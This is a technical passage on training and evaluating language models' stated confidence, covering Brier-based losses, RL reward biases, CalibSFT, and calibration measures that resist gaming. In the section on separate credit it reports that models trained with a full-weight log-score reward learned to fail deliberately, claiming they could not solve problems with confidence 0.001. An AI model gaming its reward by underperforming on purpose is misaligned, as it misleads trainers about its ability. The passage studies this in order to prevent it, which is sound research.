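*ConfTuner* keeps the written number but replaces token cross-entropy with a loss it calls the tokenized Brier score. The model writes an answer and then a percentage. At that point a program reads the probability πᵢ that the model gives to each allowed number cᵢ, from 0% to 100%, and computes

loss = sum over i of πᵢ(cᵢ − z)²

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its number many times for the same answer. When we also average over outcomes, the loss is p(1 − p) plus the average of the squared distances (cᵢ − p)², weighted by πᵢ. A weighted average is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest term, so the model minimizes its loss by always writing the allowed number nearest to p. For p = 0.667, that is 67%. If p is exactly halfway between two allowed numbers, any mixture of the two is optimal.

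Scoring the average number instead, (sum of πᵢcᵢ − z)², would not penalize the spread, as with the averaged reports in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

The method needs only one outcome per answer, not a success rate. *ConfTuner* tested it on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training on HotpotQA and evaluating on HotpotQA and four other datasets. The last column of the table gives the best average among two earlier training methods and a method that averages the confidences from three prompts.

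| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before and after | Average ECE on five datasets, before and after | Best alternative, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48, 0.04 | 0.28, 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63, 0.42 | 0.38, 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.19 | 0.37 |

The tokenized Brier score had the best average for every model, but the gains were uneven. Qwen2.5-7B remained badly calibrated even on the dataset it was trained on, and its ECE on school maths problems stayed at 0.13. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, averaging over three prompts worked better for this model than training with the tokenized Brier score (0.12 against 0.18). Strict propriety determines where the optimum is, but training evidently left this model well short of it.

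Some systems report confidence without writing numbers. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trains a model that writes no text, but chooses among options listed by the user and outputs the probability it computes for each. Cross-entropy is harmless there because the model should report exactly this distribution. If 70% of annotators chose an option, its target is 0.7, and the model learns to output 0.7. *SanSi* adds the Brier score to cross-entropy, which keeps the same optimum. The model runs its layers up to eight times before producing its final probabilities. Accuracy rose from 70.4% after the third pass to 72.0% after the eighth, but ECE also rose slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09, because confidence kept growing after most answers had stopped changing.

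Reinforcement learning can reach the same optimum with a simple reward. Suppose a model gives probability cₖ to each option k and draws one option from these probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the drawn option is right and 0 if not, minus the probability it stated for that option. With a stated probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one.

The basic update in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the logarithm of the drawn option's probability. Let zₖ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Since cₖ∇ln cₖ = ∇cₖ, the average update over draws is

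sum of cₖ(zₖ − cₖ)∇ln cₖ = sum of (zₖ − cₖ)∇cₖ = −½∇[sum of (zₖ − cₖ)²]

The expression in brackets is Brier's original score, which sums the squared errors over all options, so the average update is half a gradient descent step on that score. With two options, the score is 2(c − z)², so the average update is a full gradient descent step on (c − z)².

The derivation holds only if the program treats the reward as a fixed number. If the program also differentiated through the stated probability inside the reward, it would maximise the expected reward itself. With two options and p = 0.7, the optimal stated probability would be 0.6 (own derivation).

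The update is right only on average. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to the right one of two options. Half of its average update comes from the one draw in ten that picks the wrong option (own arithmetic), so a small batch can easily miss it. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, recommend applying a proper scoring rule directly whenever the right answer is known. It reaches the same optimum, they say, as the policy gradient of a reward in the style of Jev's, without the variance. (TypeSafe, the company behind Jev, has named its training method but not published it.)

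### Numbers the model never tries

A model that writes its confidence after long reasoning usually learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards only the number the model sampled. A number the model almost never writes therefore has almost no chance of being reinforced, even if it would earn a higher reward.

Wang and colleagues make this precise. Let uᵢ be the expected reward for writing cᵢ, and let J be the model's current average reward. The gradient for the logit of cᵢ is

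πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Under a Brier reward, uᵢ and J differ by at most 1, so the gradient is at most πᵢ in size. If the model writes one number with probability 1 − ε, the sizes of these gradients sum to at most 2ε. This limit holds however bad that number is, so when ε is small, training pushes the model away from it only weakly.

Suppose an answer is right with probability 0.3, but the model writes 0.95 in 99% of draws and 0.30 in 1%. The gradient of the expected Brier reward towards 0.30 is then 0.004. It would be 0.11, about 25 times as large, if the model wrote each number half of the time. A group of eight answers also has only an 8% chance of including 0.30 at all. Token cross-entropy on an example that contains "0.30" gives a gradient of 0.99, because that gradient is one minus the model's probability of writing that text. Imitation is therefore a good way to introduce numbers the model doesn't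 use yet, although it is a bad way to teach the exact number.

The tokenized Brier score still gives only small updates to numbers with a low probability πᵢ, because its gradient has the same form, πᵢ(uᵢ − J), with the sign reversed (own derivation). It does remove the randomness of sampling a number, since every allowed number contributes at each step.

Models got stuck in this way in experiments by Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two other methods. Eight answers to the same question contained on average fewer than 5.3 different confidence values throughout training. ECE in the training data fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, while AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models had lowered their confidence overall without getting better at spotting wrong answers. After RLCR, accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a set of hard science and maths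 problems, than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

RLCR raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 over eight maths benchmarks, although AUROC fell during training. The training runs discarded questions whose eight answers were all right or all wrong. Those questions are the easiest to tell apart, so the training figures probably understate what the model learned.

### How group rewards can move the optimum

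When GRPO normalises the rewards in a group of G answers, subtracting the average is harmless because it only multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can do harm, as forecasting real events shows most clearly.

When a model forecasts future events, the Brier score can be the only reward, because the model can't make an event more predictable by answering badly. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On several dates before each event was settled, the model searched news articles available at the time and gave a probability for each possible outcome. Its reward for each forecast was the negative Brier score, apart from penalties for format errors. On new events from March to May 2026, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626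 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another, in Brier's original form, where the worst score is 2. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771 and 0.680, so before training the model did only slightly better than that on the first benchmark. Tests that separated finding evidence from judging it showed that the model improved at both.

All forecasts in such a group share one outcome. If they cluster around 0.7, their Brier scores differ less when the event happens than when it doesn't, because the squared gaps to 1 are smaller than the squared gaps to 0. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores therefore gives more weight to the event happening than to it not happening, which shifts the optimal forecast.

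When the forecasts cluster tightly around m, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the odds by about m/(1 − m). If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecasts are near 0.7, the effective target is 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and it keeps moving towards certainty (own arithmetic). GRPO adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which weakens the effect when the forecasts barely differ.

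Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first described this drift towards overconfidence for yes/no outcomes. They found that without the division, the gradients are approximately unbiased and the predictions calibrated. Ye and colleagues extended the result to several outcomes, where the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between options. In their experiments, the division worsened the probabilities but hardly changed how often the top option was right, so a trainer who watches only accuracy would miss the problem.

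The problem is probably milder for confidence in answers. Each answer in a group has its own outcome, so the same standard deviation applies to right and wrong answers, much like a weight on the question. But if the model always succeeds or always fails on a question and can't tell which, all its answers share one outcome and the distortion returns (own derivation), so it is safer to leave out the division.

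### Separate credit for the answer and the number

GRPO also gives every token in a response the same credit. Under RLCR, a right answer with a stated confidence of 0.1 gets a reward of only 0.19. If the group's average reward is 0.4, training makes every token of that response less likely, including the correct derivation, even though only the stated confidence was at fault.

Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, split the response into two blocks. Tokens in the solution get credit only for correctness, and tokens in the confidence block, which also contains a short self-analysis, get credit only for the Brier score. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.6 can score well compared with the other wrong answers in its group but poorly compared with the right ones, so the group's average score is a misleading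 baseline. The team instead compares each right answer's Brier score with the average for right answers, and each wrong answer's score with the average for wrong ones.

This comparison reduces noise but introduces a small bias, because each answer is part of the average it is compared with. This multiplies the answer's update by 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of answers in the group with the same outcome. Updates for the rarer outcome therefore shrink more, and an answer that is the only wrong one in its group has an update of zero. With the team's groups of 32 and p = 0.9, the optimal confidence rises to about 0.93 for a model that can't tell the answers apart. Comparing each answer only with the *other* answers that share its outcome, or with zero when there are none, would remove the bias (own derivation).

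The results are about as good as RLCR's. On MATH-500, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 67.9% with separate credit, compared with 0.06 and 68.7% with RLCR. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the differences were small, and each method did better in some comparisons. On very hard competition problems, one model had an ECE of 0.10 with separate credit and 0.13 with RLCR, while the other had 0.13 with separate credit and 0.09 with RLCR.

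Separate credit has the clearest advantage with the log score. When a single reward includes the log score at full weight, the model can increase its reward by failing deliberately. In Pavlenko and colleagues' experiments, the model often converged to claiming that it could not solve the problem, with a confidence of 0.001. With separate credit, the solution tokens gain no reward from failure, and this behavior disappeared. Training was slower than with the Brier score, with 69.7% accuracy on MATH-500 after 512 steps compared with 75.1% for Brier, but the log score reached 76.7% after 1,024 steps, with an ECE of 0.03. A trainer who can mark where the answer ends therefore has more freedom in choosing the scoring rule.

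### CalibSFT: imitation first, then a proper reward

If reinforcement learning can't discover confidence values that the model never writes, the model can first learn to write them by imitation. CalibSFT, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, does this by adding a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. It leaves the later reward unchanged.

The team had Qwen3-8B answer 36,915 maths questions 50 times each, which produced about 1.85 million answers. They computed each question's success rate from all 50 attempts, then dropped answers that were unfinished or had the wrong format. In each remaining answer, they replaced the model's confidence with the blended target for λ = 0.5, rounded to two decimals, and left the reasoning unchanged.

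A right answer on a question with k successes gets the target 0.50 + k/100, and a wrong one gets k/100. This makes 100 possible targets, from 0.00 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 1.00. The team drew 349 answers for each, giving 34,900 training examples.

The loss has two halves with equal weight:

- token cross-entropy on the reasoning and the answer, for right answers only
- token cross-entropy on the confidence, for all answers

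The model thus learns to give its wrong answers low confidence without learning to produce them. Averaging the loss separately over the reasoning and the confidence keeps the long reasoning from outweighing the few digits of the confidence. When the team dropped this averaging and also trained the model to imitate wrong reasoning, ECE on the maths benchmarks was 0.28, compared with 0.17 when they kept the averaging. Training on the confidence alone gave 44% accuracy, compared with 59% for the full method.

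The team then ran five kinds of reinforcement learning, starting each from both the original model and the CalibSFT model. The five were RLCR, DCPO (from Ma and colleagues), the two-step log-score method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, CoCA and C3RL. They tested on eight maths benchmarks and eight general ones, including trivia and reading comprehension. ECE and AUROC are in percentage points here, and the result without CalibSFT comes first.

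| Method | ECE, maths | ECE, general | AUROC, maths | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 14.46, 8.59 | 31.17, 18.20 | 82.4, 86.3 | 69.4, 71.3 |
| Two-step log score | 16.94, 14.28 | 23.98, 18.89 | 81.1, 87.0 | 69.9, 73.9 |
| CoCA | 19.95, 18.51 | 24.12, 18.89 | 80.7, 85.6 | 66.8, 71.2 |
| DCPO | 12.16, 10.39 | 32.41, 17.31 | 78.2, 85.1 | 68.1, 72.8 |
| C3RL | 28.06, 14.35 | 48.00, 17.38 | 68.4, 79.7 | 62.2, 63.0 |

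Every average improved, and mean accuracy rose by more than a percentage point on both groups of benchmarks. Three runs each of RLCR and DCPO with different random seeds gave similar results, as did RLCR on a smaller model from another family. On individual benchmarks, ECE fell in 61 of 80 comparisons. But ECE on general questions was still poor, at 17 to 19 points, and CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered AUROC on these questions from 65.7 to 61.2. The model had learned about its own mistakes in maths from imitation, but this did not carry over to other subjects.

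The method also made the confidence values more varied. After RLCR alone, the three most common numbers made up 66% of all confidences on the average general benchmark, compared with 10% when CalibSFT came first. Most of this variety does not seem to be random, which would have led to a bad Brier score. On the maths benchmarks, replacing the written number with an average over possible first decimals, weighted by the model's probabilities, changed the Brier score only from 0.1277 to 0.1275. If the model were still choosing from a wide spread of values when it wrote the number, averaging should have improved the score much more.

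#### Which blend worked best

The team also compared values of λ without reinforcement learning, on a smaller training set. They built the set from 10 attempts per question, keeping one right and one wrong answer for each of 2,700 questions.

| Weight λ on the success rate | Brier score, maths | Brier score, general | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.325 | 0.389 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.299 | 0.78 |
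| 0.5 | 0.177 | 0.308 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.200 | 0.284 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.357 | 0.73 |

Training on single outcomes did worst by a wide margin, as expected from the arithmetic for a model that imitates tokens. This result applies to token imitation and is not a reason to avoid single outcomes when training uses a proper loss on the stated number.

The choice among the middle values is less certain. λ = 0.5 had the best Brier score on maths, but λ = 0.75 was better on general questions. Some of these differences may be noise. In a separate comparison of targets, a model trained on success rates alone, apparently with the same examples and settings as for λ = 1, had a Brier score of 0.192 on maths instead of 0.199. That difference of 0.007 is a rough measure of the noise between runs, and the gap between λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.5 is not much larger, at 0.011.

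#### What balancing did to the targets

Besides the token loss, the balanced sample also falls outside the proof about blended targets. Each target value belongs to exactly one success rate and one outcome. Drawing equally many answers per value therefore makes right and wrong answers equally common at every success rate between 0 and 1. For a question with success rate s, the average target becomes

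s/2 + 0.25

This is the same bias that comes from keeping one right and one wrong answer per question (own derivation). It should make the model underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

The benchmark results fit this prediction. On GSM8K, a set of easy school problems, ECE rose from 3 points in the original model to 31 after CalibSFT alone. Since the model got 95% of the answers right, nearly all of that gap must be underconfidence. On three years of a competition, the model solved 36% to 47% of the problems, a range in which the formula predicts little distortion, and ECE was 7 to 9 points. RLCR then removed most of the distortion and brought ECE on GSM8K back to 3 points.

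Wang and colleagues tested balancing and describe calibration with and without it as comparable. Their table is probably mislabelled. It is labelled as covering only DeepScaleR-Eval, the 2,000 held-out questions from the training source, but the balanced model's accuracy of 58.5% and ECE of 14.2 points match the averages over all eight maths benchmarks. On DeepScaleR-Eval alone, the same model had an accuracy of 61.3% and an ECE of 17.3 points.

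Balancing gave a lower ECE (14.2 against 16.4) but a slightly worse Brier score (0.173 against 0.166) and a lower AUROC (79.9 against 81.7). It clearly made the confidences more varied, as the share at exactly 0 or 1 fell from 76% to 14%. The team considers this variety critical for the later stage. That is plausible given the exploration problem, but the comparison ends before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't test the claim.

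The reinforcement learning stage also had a selection problem, because for RLCR, CoCA and DCPO the team kept only questions whose eight answers included both right and wrong ones. For a question with p = 0.9, all eight answers are right 43% of the time, and those groups are dropped. The success rate in the remaining groups is 0.82, so the confidence reward is highest when the model states 0.82 instead of 0.9 (own arithmetic). RLCR was underconfident on the easy MATH-500 and overconfident on harder benchmarks, which fits this bias, though other causes could produce the same pattern. Training the confidence tokens on the all-right and all-wrong groups as well would avoid the bias, even if those groups are no use for learning to solve the problem.

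The other reservation is the amount of computation required. The supervised training took about 9 GPU-hours and collecting 50 answers per question took another 147, compared with 127 for 200 steps of RLCR. The full recipe thus needs more than twice the computation of RLCR alone, and longer reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation might have closed part of the gap. Trainers can reuse the collected answers with every later method, and collecting only 10 answers per question takes about 32 GPU-hours.

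## Checking whether the trained confidence is honest

To check a trained model's confidence, an evaluator collects its answers to many new questions and compares the stated probabilities with how often the answers are right.

Before collecting data, the evaluator should decide whether the stated confidence represents a question-level or a response-level probability, since the two need different checks. The prompt, sampling temperature and length limit should match what users will face, because each affects how often the model is right. The evaluator also needs a rule for answers without a readable confidence number. If these are dropped, a model that omits the number on hard questions will look better than it is.

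The test set should contain only questions that were not used in training, even with different sampled answers. Suppose training used 40 of a question's 50 sampled answers, and the other 10 go into the test set. The model may already have learned that question's success rate from the training targets, and the test would then overstate how well it judges unfamiliar questions.

She can then read the Brier score, calibration and discrimination together, because each of them can look good when another is bad.

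### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how calibration and discrimination combine in the Brier score. Group the answers by their stated confidence. Let group k contain a share fₖ of all answers, with confidence cₖ and accuracy qₖ, and let q̄ be the overall accuracy. Within a group, the average Brier score splits as it did for a single probability:

(cₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

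The second term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. The variance of all outcomes together, q̄(1 − q̄), is the average variance within groups plus the variance between them. Averaging over groups and substituting gives

Brier score = sum of fₖ(cₖ − qₖ)² − sum of fₖ(qₖ − q̄)² + q̄(1 − q̄)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which measures how much the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy. Higher resolution lowers the score. The last term is the outcome uncertainty, which doesn't depend on the confidences.

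Suppose half of the questions have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.3, so the overall accuracy is 0.6. Three ways of reporting confidence give these results (own arithmetic).

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
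| Honest, 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 |

ECE is the sum of fₖ|cₖ − qₖ|, so it measures only calibration. The constant 0.6 has a better ECE than the reports of 1 and 0, even though those reports separate likely successes from likely failures and have a better Brier score. Apart from sampling error, the constant and the honest reports have the same ECE, so ECE is not a strictly proper score. In finite samples it isn't even proper. With 100 questions, chance alone gives the honest reports an expected ECE of about 0.043 and the constant about 0.039, because the honest reports split the data into smaller groups (own arithmetic).

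The uncertainty term, q̄(1 − q̄), is a useful baseline because it is the Brier score of a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with RLCR alone got 44% of the general questions right, so its baseline was at most 0.246 (own arithmetic). Its Brier score was 0.311, much better than the original model's 0.452 but still worse than the baseline. With CalibSFT before RLCR, the score was 0.232.

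Methods with similar Brier scores can also have different problems. On the maths benchmarks, RLCR and the two-step log-score method had nearly the same Brier score after CalibSFT, 0.128 and 0.129, but their ECEs were 8.6 and 14.3 points. The two-step method ranked its answers slightly better despite its higher ECE.

### Bins, small samples and repeated answers

When a model gives many different confidence values, evaluators usually sort them into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. Errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of answers given 0.82, which are right 92% of the time, and answers given 0.98, which are right 88% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so its calibration error appears to be zero, while separate bins would each show an error of 0.10 (own arithmetic). Murphy's split is also no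 longer exact when the confidences in a bin differ.

Bins that are too narrow cause the opposite problem, where even honest confidences look badly calibrated. If every answer has its own confidence value, each group contains one answer and its accuracy is 0 or 1. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that tiny changes to the confidences can therefore raise ECE sharply. For example, a model that writes 0.5 on every answer and gets half of them right has an ECE of 0. Changing each confidence by a different amount in the sixth decimal place raises its unbinned ECE to about 0.5.

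Small samples also add error. If an honest model's confidences are spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone gives it an expected ECE of about 0.045 with 500 answers and about 0.10 with 100 (own arithmetic). A difference of 0.03 between two methods on a benchmark of 500 problems may therefore be noise. Pavlenko and colleagues report standard errors for all their measures, which seems the minimum for such comparisons.

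Repeated answers to one question don't count as separate evidence. Wang and colleagues sample 32 answers to each of the 30 problems in a year's AIME competition. In the worst case, where a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.09, no matter how many answers the model gives to each problem. Treating the 960 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.016 (own arithmetic). To estimate error margins, the evaluator should resample whole questions.

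Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to avoid choosing bins. The method sorts answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its group lowers the Brier score, and the drop measures miscalibration. The gap between this adjusted score and the score from giving every answer the same, best-scoring confidence measures discrimination.

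In their solar flare data, this approach shows why two forecasters with similar Brier scores did worse than the leader. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had the weakest discrimination of the four competitors, so it needs better evidence. Trinity College Dublin's probabilities were too high, so it could improve just by lowering them.

Isotonic regression also fits some noise, so it finds a little miscalibration even in an honest model. A simulation can show how much to expect. The evaluator keeps the stated confidences, draws an artificial outcome for each answer that is 1 with probability c, the answer's stated confidence, and 0 otherwise, and then recomputes the calibration measure. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range an honest model would produce.

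### Calibration measures that resist gaming

Other calibration measures also favor constant reports, so the problem isn't specific to ECE's grouping. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. They found that none of the known calibration measures were truthful. Under all of them, replacing every report with the average report never raises the error, whatever the outcomes are, and often lowers it.

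Their extreme example has true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster almost never repeats a number, so her unbinned ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an ECE close to zero in a large sample. Even one who always reports a slightly wrong constant has a lower ECE than the honest forecaster.

Squaring the gaps isn't enough to fix this. The usual squared version divides each bin's squared total error by the number of answers in the bin. Chance then adds roughly the same amount for every bin in use, so a forecaster can reduce the noise by reporting fewer distinct probabilities.

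Hartline and colleagues remove that division. Their averaged two-bin calibration error, ATB, works as follows for N answers:

1. Pick a threshold θ at random between 0 and 1, and separate the answers with confidence below θ from the rest.
2. Add up c − z in each of the two bins and square each sum.
3. Add the squares, divide by N², and average the result over all thresholds.

If outcomes are independent, their variances add up to the same total however the reports divide them into bins. The expected ATB is therefore the ATB calculated with each outcome replaced by its true probability p, plus the sum of p(1 − p) divided by N². Only the first term depends on the reports, and it is zero when they are honest.

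For 100 questions drawn from the earlier example, the expected ATB is 0.0015 for honest reports, 0.0024 for a constant report of 0.6, and 0.027 for reports of 1 and 0 (own arithmetic). Honest reports now score best, but their lead over the constant is tiny and shrinks as the sample grows. ATB removes the incentive to misreport, but an evaluator still needs the Brier score or AUROC to detect uninformative confidence.

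A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can game a calibration measure more easily. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* gives an example in which a block of fair coin flips is followed by some events that are certain not to happen and others that are certain to happen. If the coins land heads too often, the forecaster assigns 0.5 to some events that she knows won't happen. Exactly half of the events she assigned 0.5 then turn out to have happened, and her ECE is zero. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) gives a variant in which the honest forecaster's ECE stays above 1/12 however long the sequence is, while a strategic forecaster gets zero.

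Gokul and colleagues prove that, in the sequential setting, no calibration measure can remove this incentive completely if it reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in large samples. This is because bad luck can make an honest forecaster look badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of heads for n fair coin flips, which all come up tails, and then forecasts n events that are certain to happen. Honest reporting leaves n forecasts of 0.5 for events that never happened. Reporting 0.5 for the certain events too makes the record look perfectly calibrated, because half of the 2n events happened. Such luck is very rare, so the unavoidable incentive can be tiny. The researchers construct nearly truthful measures by subtracting an allowance for sampling error and adding a small multiple of the Brier score.

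This matters for a model that forecasts a stream of real events and receives the results, but much less for a fixed set of test questions whose outcomes the model never receives.

### What a low loss guarantees

The honest probability minimises a proper loss over all possible reports, but a trained model may not be able to produce all of them. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that even a simple model trained to its optimum can be miscalibrated. In their example, one class has values spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its probabilities are wrong even when it reaches its lowest possible log loss.

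Under any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if replacing any of its confidence values with another would not lower its average loss. For example, if answers given 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, replacing 0.8 with 0.6 lowers the average Brier score. A perfectly calibrated model can still have a loss far above the lowest possible one.

For a model that is only approximately calibrated, Błasiok and colleagues allow gentle adjustments, which add an amount that changes no faster than the confidence itself. They call the largest possible reduction in the Brier score the post-processing gap. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, the highest average of (z − c)η(c) over functions η that have values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. Their main theorem is

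(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

The proof of the first inequality constructs the adjustment. If some η gives an average of β, adding βη(c) to every confidence lowers the Brier score by at least β². For the reports of 1 and 0 in the earlier example, the smooth calibration error is 0.15 and the gap is 0.05, which is between the bounds of 0.0225 and 0.30 (my calculation). A similar result holds for the log score if the adjustment is added to the logit.

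The theorem concerns the loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that older image classifiers were badly calibrated because they memorised small training sets, which left their test loss easy to improve. They expect large modern networks to do better, because a network with enough layers can learn the adjustment itself. Their argument about large networks is heuristic, and it is weaker for written confidence trained by reinforcement learning, where a model may never sample the number that would improve its score.

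Related work covers other settings:

- *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) covers calibration within many groups at once, for networks of suitable sizes. Its key lemma also turns a calibration violation of size β into a reduction in loss of at least β².
- *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) uses the post-processing gap to bound calibration error for training with a penalty on large parameters.
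- *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies the idea to language models by grouping all the texts that express the same answer. The model's probabilities for these groups are calibrated exactly when no perturbation from a certain family lowers its loss. One such perturbation makes every answer in the leading group less likely whenever the group's probability is 70%. This result concerns the probabilities with which a model gives its answers, not a number it writes afterwards.

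The theory suggests testing the trained confidence by fitting a simple adjustment on one held-out set and measuring how much it lowers the Brier score on another. A large drop means that training missed an easy improvement. Yang and colleagues used isotonic regression to adjust the confidence of models that had no special confidence training. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, the squared error of the written confidence fell from 0.467 to 0.027, probably in large part because the adjustment corrected for how rarely the model succeeds there. For gpt-oss-20b on maths problems, the error rose slightly, from 0.019 to 0.022, so there was no easy improvement to make.

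### One outcome or a success rate

A confidence stated before the answer should match the model's success rate on the question. Yang and colleagues test this by asking the model for its probability c of solving a question, sampling 100 answers to measure its success rate s, and averaging (c − s)² over questions.

Scoring a confidence against a single outcome instead of the model's success rate p on that question adds p(1 − p) to the expected Brier score. This term is the same for two confidence methods applied to one model, but it can differ between models. Suppose one model solves every question half of the time, while another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. If each model's confidence equals its success rate on every question, both score 0 against success rates, but against single outcomes the first has an expected score of 0.25 and the second 0 (own arithmetic).

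An evaluator should compare a confidence stated after the answer with that answer's own outcome, not with the success rate on the question. Suppose the success rate is p = 0.6, and the model honestly reports 0.9 for careful attempts and 0.3 for shaky ones. Each of these confidences has a squared error of 0.09 against the success rate, while an uninformative 0.6 on every attempt gets 0.

The success rate s measured from n answers to a question contains sampling error, which adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected squared error, where p is the true success rate. This addition is at most 0.0025 for 100 answers but can reach 0.031 for eight. Subtracting s(1 − s)/(n − 1) for each question removes the addition on average (own derivation).

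The choice of baseline also matters. Yang and colleagues compare each method with confidences drawn at random between 0 and 1, which are very easy to beat. Always writing 0.5 gives an error exactly 1/12 (0.083) lower on any dataset. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, random confidences have an error of 0.211, so a constant 0.5 has an error of 0.128 (own arithmetic). The classifier that reads the model's internal activations, usually the best method for this model, had an error of 0.157, which is better than random but worse than always writing 0.5.

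### From symptom to cause

Adjusting the model's stated confidence with a function that always rises can correct the level of the numbers but can't change their ranking. Testing such an adjustment helps to show whether the model has the right information but uses the wrong scale, or whether its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the ranking is poor, the evaluator can train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict which answers are correct. If the classifier ranks new answers much better than the stated confidence does, the activations contain information that the stated confidence leaves out.

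When confidence is pulled towards the question's average accuracy, answers to harder questions are more often right than answers to easier ones given the same confidence. With the blended target for λ = 0.5 and n = 50, the optimal confidence is 0.51r + 0.49p, where r is the response-level probability and p is the question's average accuracy. Among answers given 0.6, those to questions with p = 0.4 are then right about 79% of the time, and those to questions with p = 0.8 only about 41%. A model whose confidence merely fails to account for question difficulty would show the reverse pattern (own derivation).

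Comparing subjects also requires checking both whether average confidence matches accuracy and whether it ranks the subjects correctly. Wang and colleagues found that CalibSFT raised the correlation between RLCR's average confidence and its accuracy across eight general benchmarks from 0.51 to 0.73. But poor calibration can still occur with a high correlation. After CalibSFT, CoCA's average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.98 with its accuracy across the eight maths benchmarks, yet its ECE there was 18.5 points.

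| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stuck on a few values | Reinforcement learning rarely sampled other numbers | Fix an answer and read the probability of every allowed number. Then repeat the training from a model that already uses the whole range, and see whether ranking improves. |
| Confidence pulled towards the average | The target included the success rate, although the model had read the answer | Compare answers with equal confidence, grouped by the success rate of the *other* attempts at the question. Accuracy should be higher on the harder questions. |
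| Good ECE with chance-level ranking | The model learned its overall accuracy but not the signs of a wrong answer | Check that the Brier score is close to q̄(1 − q̄), then see whether a classifier on the activations ranks better. |
| Falling accuracy with low confidence | The scoring term is too heavy, so trying to answer earns little or nothing extra | Look for empty or trivial answers to questions the model used to solve. Retrain with a smaller w and see whether accuracy recovers. |
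| Good results only on familiar questions | The model learned success rates or signs of error that are specific to the training subjects | Test on a whole new subject, then refit the scale on some of its questions. If ECE recovers, the level was wrong. If AUROC is also poor, the signs of error did not transfer. |
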